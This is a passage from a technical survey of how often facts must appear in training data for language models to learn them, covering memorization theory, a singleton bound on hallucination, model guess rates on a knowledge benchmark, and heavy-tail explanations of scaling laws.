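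This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the mechanism accounts for a small part of the accuracy on ImageNet, and the thresholds for a pair are a matter of judgement. MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit, showed much less memorization, as expected. Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs less compute because it retrains only the last layer of a network, but it completely failed to detect memorized examples. Most of the memorization therefore seems to happen in the deeper layers that build the model's representation of an image.

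Brown, Bun and colleagues extended the theory in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021). In Feldman's model the learner has to store a label for each singleton, whereas they constructed tasks in which it has to store nearly the whole example. In one task, each subpopulation has a few features with fixed values, and the rest vary at random. Comparing two members of a subpopulation would help the learner identify the fixed features, but when it has seen only one, it has to retain almost everything about that example to be accurate, even though most of the information is irrelevant to the task. The result suggests how a model could retain personal details that are irrelevant to its task, but the tasks in the paper are artificial, and the proof doesn't establish how closely real text resembles them.

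### Objections to the memorization argument

Subpopulations are hard to observe because Feldman treats them as products of the learner's own representation, which need not match any category a person would recognize. Their frequencies can't be counted the way word frequencies can, and Feldman and Zhang concede that the theory "cannot be directly verified" for this reason. A model with better features might also divide the data differently. If it can recognize an unfamiliar bird using features it learned from other birds, that bird isn't a separate subpopulation for the model, and the model doesn't need to memorize the single picture of it. The CIFAR-100 experiments partly address this concern, since networks with different architectures memorized similar sets of examples. But those networks all learned from the same small data set, and a model that has already trained on billions of pictures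 may have less need to memorize.

The assumption about noise is reasonable for benchmark data sets, where the error rate is low, but much less safe for web text. In some of FineWeb2's small languages, wrong language labels far outnumbered right ones before cleaning, so a learner would do better to ignore such a label on a lone document. Spam raises the same difficulty, because a page of shuffled keywords can also be a singleton.

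Feldman's theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because it concerns the share of labels that a classifier gets wrong, while pretraining minimizes the average loss on the next token. A model can do fairly well on that loss by spreading its probability over several plausible continuations. Singletons still matter, since a name or date that appears once may be impossible to predict from anything else, but Feldman's numbers don't apply to this loss. A classifier may as well guess on an unfamiliar example because it must give some label, but a language model could abstain, and its guesses will often be false.

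### The singleton bound on hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected hallucinations to the Good-Turing estimate, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The bound applies to base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

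Birthdays are the standard example. Each question has a list of possible answers, of which one, chosen at random, is correct, and the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. The training data consists of $N$ examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of questions that receive a real answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on this data satisfies

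$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The intuition comes from the missing mass, which here is the share of birthdays in new text that belong to people whose birthdays were not in the training data. If 15% of the training examples are singletons, this share is about 15%. People who write about a birthday usually give the date, so a model that imitates their text will give one too. For these people it can only guess the date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

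The proof by Kalai and colleagues instead uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/m$. They test this classifier on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones, and show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For a birthday that the data doesn't contain, the classifier can do no better than chance, an error rate of one half. Doubling that gives one, so the model should be wrong nearly every time it names a date on those questions.

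Calibration has a narrow meaning here. Let $P$ be the total probability that the model gives to all statements it rates above the threshold, and let $Q$ be the share of real text that those statements make up. Then $\delta$ is the difference between $P$ and $Q$. To see why pretraining should make it small, multiply the probabilities of all those statements by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. The average loss changes by

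$$-Q \ln s + \ln(sP + 1 - P)$$

and the slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $P - Q$. Unless $P$ and $Q$ are equal, a small adjustment in one direction or the other reduces the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should have removed the difference. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 fit this account. They show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, although they measure calibration in a different way from $\delta$.

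### How far the bound reaches

The correction terms can be large. Suppose the million items are people and each draw is a sentence stating one person's birthday. The singleton rate is 15%. The term with $m$ subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the term with $N$ subtracts 11.8, leaving a guaranteed minimum error rate of only about 2.7%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum would be about 14%. The bound also weakens when there are fewer possible answers. With 20 wrong answers per question, $2/m$ is 10 percentage points, and with a true-or-false question the bound falls below zero and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

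They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound. In the million-item example, an efficient algorithm would have an error rate of at most about 16%. The singleton rate is therefore a sensible prediction of a calibrated model's error rate in this setting, though the strict guarantee can be far lower.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the formula divides the number of singletons by the number of training examples, including repeats. Dividing by the number of distinct facts can give a very different figure. In the million-item example, 69% of the distinct items are singletons, but the singleton rate is 15%.

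The most restrictive condition is that facts must be arbitrary. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, but many rare facts are at least partly predictable. A model that has never read about a particular Finnish village can still guess its currency and the language on its road signs. The bound covers only what can't be inferred this way. *Innovation* (2026) proves another lower bound based on missing mass. It holds in some cases where Kalai and Vempala's original bound is vacuous, but the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees is lower for the same missing mass, and its assumptions still restrict which facts it covers.

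The theorem's assumptions that the training data contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way are less troubling. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when either assumption fails, so the lower bound should still hold. They also expect more when users' questions don't follow the proportions of the training data, but this seems less certain. The error rate should be lower than the singleton rate suggests if users ask mostly about celebrities, and higher if they ask about their neighbours.

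The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it models ordinary text very poorly, so $\delta$ is large and the bound does not constrain its error rate. Developers of assistants can make the same trade. Training after pretraining can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the model then no longer imitates the way people write.

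### How often models guess

Many models guess even when asked not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such guessing to the way benchmarks are scored. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

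They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test uses the one-point penalty and has 6,000 questions, each with a short, exact answer, on 42 topics from law and medicine to programming. Models had no access to search or other tools. The instructions told them to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong, but gave no numerical threshold. Another model marked each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

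The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The test also measures what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it is a guess rate. A rate of 50% means the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not half of all questions. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with guess rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but had a lower guess rate, 26%.

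Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. The table shows results on the revised test, taken from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The figures for wrong answers and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follow from the net scores and guess rates.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
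|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. Leading models differ almost fifteenfold in how often they guess, and the most accurate models are not the ones that guess least. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a lower net score because it guesses much more often.

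Small differences in these rates deserve less weight than large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Gemini 4 Argon had a guess rate of 15% on the older version of the test. Its rate on the revised version was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Because no threshold for "confident" is stated, the rates may also reflect how models interpret the word, as well as how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge.

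These results can't confirm or refute the singleton bound, which applies to base models and arbitrary facts. The questions come from authoritative publications, and nobody outside the developers knows how often each answer occurred in the training data. But the spread suggests that rare facts don't fully explain hallucination in released models. If all of these developers train on broadly similar web text, as seems likely, the fifteenfold difference must come mostly from what they do afterwards. Abstaining also doesn't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon rarely stated a falsehood, but it answered only about half of the questions correctly.

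## How often a fact must appear to be learned

The singleton bound covers facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears, but the number of appearances needed depends on the model's size and the rest of the corpus. For a small model, even thousands of appearances can be too few.

### Counting a fact's appearances

A fact's frequency is the number of training documents that state it, in any wording. Nobody can count this directly in a corpus of billions of documents, so researchers count a proxy that is easier to find.

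Researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears by counting the documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for several large corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that decides which person or place a name refers to. Many of these documents don't state the fact. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. Counting mentions of just one of the two names is a worse measure. Accuracy rises with these counts overall, but the two are unrelated among questions whose subject and answer appear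 together in fewer than five documents.

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner et al., 2025) uses a stricter rule, counting a fact in Wikipedia only when both names appear in the same sentence. This excludes many accidental pairings, but it misses a birthplace given in a sentence that uses "he" instead of the person's name.

Searching for names also causes errors. A text search for "Buffalo" finds a city, an animal and a football team, and it misses passages that call the team "the Bills". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels the mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, using the site's own hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. At least 97% of the passages retrieved for an entity with these labels mentioned it, even far down the list. That share fell to 84% for one form of text search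 and to 27% for another that also searched for nicknames.

Popularity is the easiest proxy for how often a fact appears in training data, and often the only one available when that data is secret. Researchers use Wikipedia page views, the number of entries about something in the database Wikidata, or the number of papers on a topic. These figures measure interest in a person or subject as a whole, so they can overstate how often an obscure fact about a famous person appears. Gottesman and colleagues compared several proxies on their own 1-billion-parameter model and found that the number of passages naming both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views did.

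### Evidence from retraining

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts of relevant documents with the answers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of models with public training data. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% for those with about 10,000. In concurrent work, Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern using page views to measure popularity. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about popular and unpopular entities, and models answered reliably from memory only when the entity was popular.

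Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by having people answer questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the corpus. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on what was left, did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

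The experiment is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, but the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have lowered its accuracy somewhat anyway. The experiment also deleted all the relevant documents at once, so it shows only that going from thousands of documents to none destroys recall. The evidence for how recall changes between those extremes is still correlational.

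### Recall, model size and topic frequency

The most detailed recent curve comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automatic service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against public indexes, and another model judged its relevance. They multiplied the resulting two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

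For 16 models with published sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at a quality of 0.5. These are its values for three sizes of model:

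| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

On this curve, making a model ten times as large helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on a topic. A new paper mostly adds new facts to a topic and repeats only some of the old ones, so the frequency of a typical fact grows much more slowly than $S$. The equivalent increase in appearances per fact is therefore smaller than 1,600-fold.

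Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, with size accounting for 42 points and topic for 18. Smith and colleagues report 74% to 94% within single model families, where training methods differ less. However, those fits use only three to six model sizes each, and a line can easily fit three points well. Models of equal size from different families differed in quality by as much as 0.23.

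Citation counts support the frequency explanation within topics. The median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled papers further into the tail. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

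Smith co-founded the checking service, but it never passed a fabricated reference in 301 ratings by human reviewers. It did miss 17 real ones. A more serious limit is that nobody varied the training data, and the number of papers on a topic is only a rough guide to what these models were trained on. References may also behave differently from other facts.

### The interference account

Smith and colleagues motivate their curve with superposition, the idea that a network represents more facts than it has dimensions. Each fact corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so retrieving one fact also picks up a little of many others. The typical overlap between two random directions in $N$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the interference.

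Suppose that the strength of a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency, $f^{\,s}$, and that the model recalls the fact if its signal exceeds the interference:

$$f^{\,s} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

More training text raises the left side, and a larger model lowers the right side. If $N$ also grows as a power of the number of parameters, and fact frequency grows as a power of the number of works, the logarithms of $P$ and $S$ add, as they do in the fitted curve.

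None of these three power laws has been tested separately, because the data determine only their combined exponents. The logistic function is another choice, made because it keeps quality between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues say that the data are consistent with this account but do not establish it. Other mechanisms, including the competition for capacity described below, could produce a similar curve.

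### Where frequency predicts less

*Beyond Questions* by Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested newer models with a more open-ended task, asking each for everything it knew about an entity. It measured recall, the share of facts from Wikipedia and other web pages that appeared in the model's answer, and used the number of Wikidata statements about the entity as a proxy for popularity.

| Model | Recall, under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
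|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Llama 4 Scout's recall hardly changes with popularity, but it is so low throughout that the test could hardly detect a difference. Recall also depends on how much a model writes. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, possibly because its later training made it less likely to give personal information. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% when Giordano and Razniewski raised its reasoning effort, mainly because it answered more often and at greater length. Every entity in the test had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so even the least popular group was not in the far tail.

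A fact's frequency in the training corpus predicts average accuracy across a group of facts much better than it predicts whether a model knows a particular fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public. The correlation between log frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. For each language, they then found the frequency that best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't. In English this cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. Guessing "known" every time would do almost as well, since the model got about 80% of the English facts right.

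The best cut-off was 483 documents in Greek and 3,485 in Arabic, but only 12 in Spanish. The cut-offs differ partly because names such as "Paris" are spelled the same in several languages, which makes the counts less precise. Liu and colleagues also found that the model learned some facts that were rare in other languages from English text, where they were common. This transfer was limited and mostly involved certain kinds of facts about named entities. The evidence covers only transfer from English, though a fact that is common in Finnish pages might also help a model answer in English.

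Model size matters most for facts of medium frequency. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models of four designs on the same Wikipedia text. On facts that occurred at least 1,024 times, accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, with no clear advantage for the larger models. On rarer facts it ranged from 26% to 33%, and the larger model of each design did better. Gottesman and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues used an easier test, since their models chose among given answers instead of producing one. Although the results seem opposed, both fit an S-shaped curve of accuracy against frequency, where size helps least with facts that a model nearly always or almost never gets right.

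A model can also lose facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared the results with the facts that had appeared in the training data between tests. The model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. Frequent facts were both learned and forgotten more often, probably in part because a model can only forget facts it has already learned.

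The wording of a fact may matter too. Among frequent facts, the ones the model got right had slightly more passages that named both entities in full instead of using pronouns or descriptions. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), counts of words and short word sequences in the corpus predicted when small models would learn particular facts. Single-word counts mattered most early in training, and counts of two- or three-word sequences mattered more later. A model may therefore at first favour answers that are common overall, and only later learn which answer belongs to which question.

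For recent facts, age may matter as well as frequency. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models on newly coined Korean words. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions in a reference corpus. Among words with equal counts, it also rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year since the word first appeared. This could be a real effect of age, or the reference corpus may have missed more appearances of the older words.

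### Why frequency can act as a threshold

A model can store a limited amount of information, and pretraining favors the use of that capacity that lowers the average loss most. Suppose a corpus gives the birthdays of 1,000 famous people 100 times each and those of 4,000 obscure people 10 times each. Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365, and reduces the loss by about 8.5 bits each time the birthday appears. Over the whole corpus, that is a reduction of 850 bits for a famous birthday and 85 for an obscure one. A model with room for only 1,000 birthdays therefore minimizes its loss by storing all the famous ones and none of the others. Training on the same corpus ten times multiplies every count by ten, so the famous birthdays still reduce the loss most.

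Birthdays also compete for capacity with everything else in the corpus, such as grammar and style. If the model could save 200 bits by spending the same 8.5 bits of capacity on general patterns of language, only the famous birthdays would be worth storing. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns, so spending its next 8.5 bits on more of these patterns might save only 50. All 4,000 obscure birthdays are then worth storing, and the model goes from storing none of them to all of them as soon as it has room.

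Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turn this argument into a formula. Suppose that the lowest loss a model can reach on general web text with capacity $M$ is

$$F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

with constants $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$. One more bit of capacity then lowers the loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If a fact accounts for a share $f$ of all predictions, a bit spent on that fact lowers the average loss by $f$. Ignoring a factor for the share of web text in the mixture, the fact is worth storing only if

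$$f > f_{\text{thres}} = \alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

so the threshold falls as a power of the model's capacity.

Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the biographical facts when the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%. Longer training barely helped when the share was too low. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model still knew almost none of them after seeing each about 3,000 times. In this account, learning a fact depends on its share of the training data, so the number of appearances alone can be misleading.

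In a further experiment with biographies of different frequencies, the threshold was inversely proportional to model size to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.28. With the simplest values for its own exponents, the interference account predicts only 0.5, which would make the threshold about 3 times lower for the same increase in size. The result doesn't yet rule out interference, because the account's exponents can take other values.

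The theory assumes a learner that makes the best possible use of its capacity. It predicts a sudden jump in accuracy only when many facts have the same frequency, as in the invented data. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so each can have its own threshold while accuracy over thousands of them rises smoothly. Gu and colleagues found a rough version of the predicted trend on PopQA for the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The number of page views an entity needed for a model to reach 60% accuracy generally fell as models got larger, although the rate of decline varied between families.

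### Concepts in images

Image models show a similar relation. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts appeared in captioned images with how well 34 models handled those concepts in classification, retrieval and image generation. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points would take 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that would take another 90,000.

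The trend persisted in analyses that controlled for similarity between training and test samples, and also on synthetic data. This makes it less likely that models do well on common concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of the test pictures. But the study compared existing models and did not retrain one with a concept removed, whereas Kandpal and colleagues removed documents and retrained. Common concepts may also be easier to recognize for other reasons.

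The accuracy of image models still depends strongly on how often a concept appears in the training data. This suggests that they use what they learned from common birds to recognize rare ones less than the term "zero-shot", meaning without examples made for the task, might imply.

### A case where frequency predicts almost nothing

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* did not find the same relation in a different kind of knowledge, a set of 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as "concise wording" or "active voice". One model labels texts by a criterion, and a second model tries to infer the criterion from the labels. Spangher and colleagues repeated this with 14 models of increasing ability to estimate how capable a model had to be before a criterion could be conveyed this way. They also counted how often the words in each criterion's name occur in Dolma, a large open corpus.

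If exposure drove learning, models should learn criteria with common names at lower levels of ability, so the correlation between how common a name is and the ability required should be negative. It was +0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.09. In humour and creative writing, the correlation was slightly but clearly positive, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts.

The count is a weak proxy, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. "Active" and "voice" are common words that usually have nothing to do with grammar, and Dolma stands in for training data that the study couldn't search. The null result may therefore reflect only the weakness of the proxy. But there is also reason to expect skills to differ from specific facts, because a model can learn about concise writing from millions of concise and wordy sentences that never mention the term, which isn't true of a birthday.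 The link between frequency and recall is therefore best supported for specific facts, and it shouldn't be extended to skills or judgements by counting their names.

### Remedies for rare facts

The remedy with the strongest evidence is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose so sharply for rare facts that it became higher for them than for common ones. Supplying three Wikipedia paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also helped at every frequency, and again most for rare facts, although the search itself worked slightly less well for them. The conditions were favourable because Wikipedia contained the answers. Retrieval can't help with a fact that nobody has written down or that the search fails to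 find.

Developers can also try to get more facts past the threshold during training. Training larger models does this, but it is expensive. In a test by Smith and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated from BLOOM that matching people on rare questions would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters. The tasks differ, but estimates this far apart are poor forecasts. The estimates also assume that training methods stay the same, although these methods keep improving.

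More web text of the same kind seems unlikely to help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared the number of relevant documents for each TriviaQA question across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that were rare in one corpus were generally rare in the others.

Stating a fact in fewer words lets it appear more often within the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, which made up 10% of a training mixture. They added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, keeping the biographies' total share of the mixture the same. When the short entries came to 10% of the original biographies' length, a 410-million-parameter model learned about four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about 20 times as many. The short entries contain exactly the tested facts, so the gain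 is weak evidence about how well the model learned anything else in the biographies.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest another kind of rewriting, in which developers replace words like "the team" or "he" with the full name. Their evidence is only a correlation, and they did not test the rewriting in an experiment.

Upweighting a source (giving it a larger share of the training mixture) raises the frequency of everything in it, but the model may still learn little from it if that frequency stays below the threshold. When Gu and colleagues raised invented biographies to 30% of the mixture for a 410-million-parameter model, it still recalled almost none of them, and its average score on other tasks fell by about two percentage points. A small increase can therefore worsen performance on other tasks without teaching the model the facts in the source, and a test on a small model may not show whether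 a larger one would benefit.

Discarding some of the biographies worked better. Keeping a random half doubled the frequency of each remaining biography, and accuracy rose from almost zero to 37% without an unacceptable loss elsewhere. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 40%, but at 62.5% it fell back to almost zero because each biography was again too rare. Discarding facts makes sense if a developer wants the model to learn as many as possible and doesn't mind which. It is less useful when each rare fact matters to someone, and retrieval is then the safer choice.

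## Do heavy tails explain scaling laws?

As models and corpora grow, models learn rarer facts and their loss falls as a power law. Several theorists think the heavy tail explains this. In their account, text contains an enormous number of patterns, which are anything that helps predict the next token, such as a fact, a spelling or the usual way to close a bracket in code. The frequencies of these patterns also follow a power law. With more data or parameters, a model learns rarer patterns, and each new one lowers the average loss by less because it appears less often.

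### From a tail to a power law

Let the pattern of rank $k$ have frequency

$$p_k = c\,k^{-(1+a)}$$

where $a$ is above zero, so the Zipf exponent is $1+a$. Assume that patterns are independent, that an unlearned pattern costs the same extra loss each time it comes up, and that a model learns a pattern the first time it sees it. The loss above the floor $E$ is then proportional to the unlearned mass, which is the total probability of the patterns the model hasn't learned. With $n$ fresh samples and unlimited parameters, the calculation has three steps.

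1. Pattern $k$ turns up about $n p_k$ times. The expected count falls to one at rank $K$, where $ncK^{-(1+a)} = 1$, so $K = (cn)^{1/(1+a)}$.
2. The model has seen most patterns more common than this and few of the rarer ones. The rarer ones have a total probability of $\sum_{k>K} c\,k^{-(1+a)} \approx (c/a)\,K^{-a}$.
3. Substituting the value of $K$ makes the unlearned mass proportional to $n^{-a/(1+a)}$.

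The sharp boundary at $K$ is a simplification, because chance determines which patterns near it appear. Summing exactly over all ranks changes only the constant factor.

A model with unlimited data but room for only $N$ patterns does best by storing the $N$ most common ones. The unlearned mass is then proportional to $N^{-a}$, as follows from step 2. The table shows the effect for several values of $a$.

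| $a$ | Data exponent, $a/(1+a)$ | Cut in unlearned mass from 10 times the data | Cut from 10 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 19% | 21% |
| 0.24 | 0.194 | 36% | 42% |
| 0.34 | 0.254 | 44% | 54% |

At $a = 0.24$, halving the unlearned mass takes about 36 times the data or 18 times the capacity. Extra data helps less than extra capacity because many new samples repeat patterns the model already knows, so ten times as many samples increase $K$ by a factor of only 6.4.

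A straight line on logarithmic axes also requires a tail so long that no training run gets near its end. In the earlier example of a million items with a Zipf exponent of exactly 1, the missing mass fell from 31% to 15% to 2.6% over two tenfold increases in sample size. The second increase removed a much larger share of the missing mass than the first because the sample was nearing the end of the list, so the curve bends downward.

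### Stored labels, quanta and frontiers

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter derived the data exponent for a very simple learner that stores the label of every item it has seen and cannot predict the others. The result proves that a heavy tail can produce a power law, but not that it causes the power laws seen in neural networks.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They proposed that a network's abilities come in indivisible units, or quanta, which it learns roughly in order of how often they are useful. When they trained small networks on many artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law, the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

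For real language models, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" grouped next-token predictions that pushed the parameters in similar directions and treated each group as one quantum. The group frequencies roughly followed a power law compatible with the models' scaling, though the paper calls this finding tentative. It is weaker evidence than the puzzle results because the group sizes depend partly on the clustering method.

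In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) relax some of the assumptions. They write the loss above the floor as $\sum_k p_k q_k$, where $q_k$ runs from 0 for a pattern the model has mastered to 1 for one it hasn't learned at all. They assume that models learn common patterns before rare ones, and they call the boundary between the two groups the effective frontier.

One occurrence is rarely enough to learn a fact, but requiring more does not change the exponent. Zou and colleagues show that if a pattern must appear $m$ times, the frontier moves to a rank proportional to $(n/m)^{1/(1+a)}$, and the loss still falls as $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. At $a = 0.24$, requiring 100 occurrences instead of one makes the unlearned mass about 2.4 times as large at any corpus size large enough for the formula to apply.

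Their treatment of parameters is harder to test. They assume that the number of patterns a network can hold grows as a power $g$ of its parameter count, with $g$ at most 1, so the parameter exponent is $ga$. Without an independent measurement of $g$, the theory can fit any parameter exponent up to $a$.

They also assume that the tightest limit among parameters, data and training steps determines the loss. With $g = 1$, parameters and data are in balance when data grows as parameters to the power $1+a$. Computation grows with the product of the two, so if $a = 0.24$, a developer with more computation $C$ should increase parameters as $C^{0.45}$ and data as $C^{0.55}$. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the Chinchilla model similarly recommended increasing both about equally. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing parameters much faster, as roughly $C^{0.73}$. Zou and colleagues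 argue that both recommendations solve the same problem, but with different limits determining the loss.

Dębowski connects the argument to Hilberg's hypothesis, an older proposal that the information in a text of $t$ tokens has two parts, one proportional to $t$ and another that grows as $t^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ below 1. The second part means that the rest of a text becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of it, and that this improvement never quite stops.

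Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial source, the Santa Fe process. Each token gives a fact's number and its value, 0 or 1. The value is unpredictable the first time a fact comes up and completely predictable after that. If the fact numbers follow Zipf's law, the number of distinct facts seen follows Heaps' law, and the information in their values grows at the same rate. This gives $\beta = 1/(1+a)$, and the loss of a model trained on $t$ tokens falls toward its floor as $t^{-(1-\beta)}$, the same exponent as in step 3. Hutter worked with a version of this process, as did Michaud and colleagues, but Dębowski proves the chain of laws under broader conditions.

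### Checking the exponents

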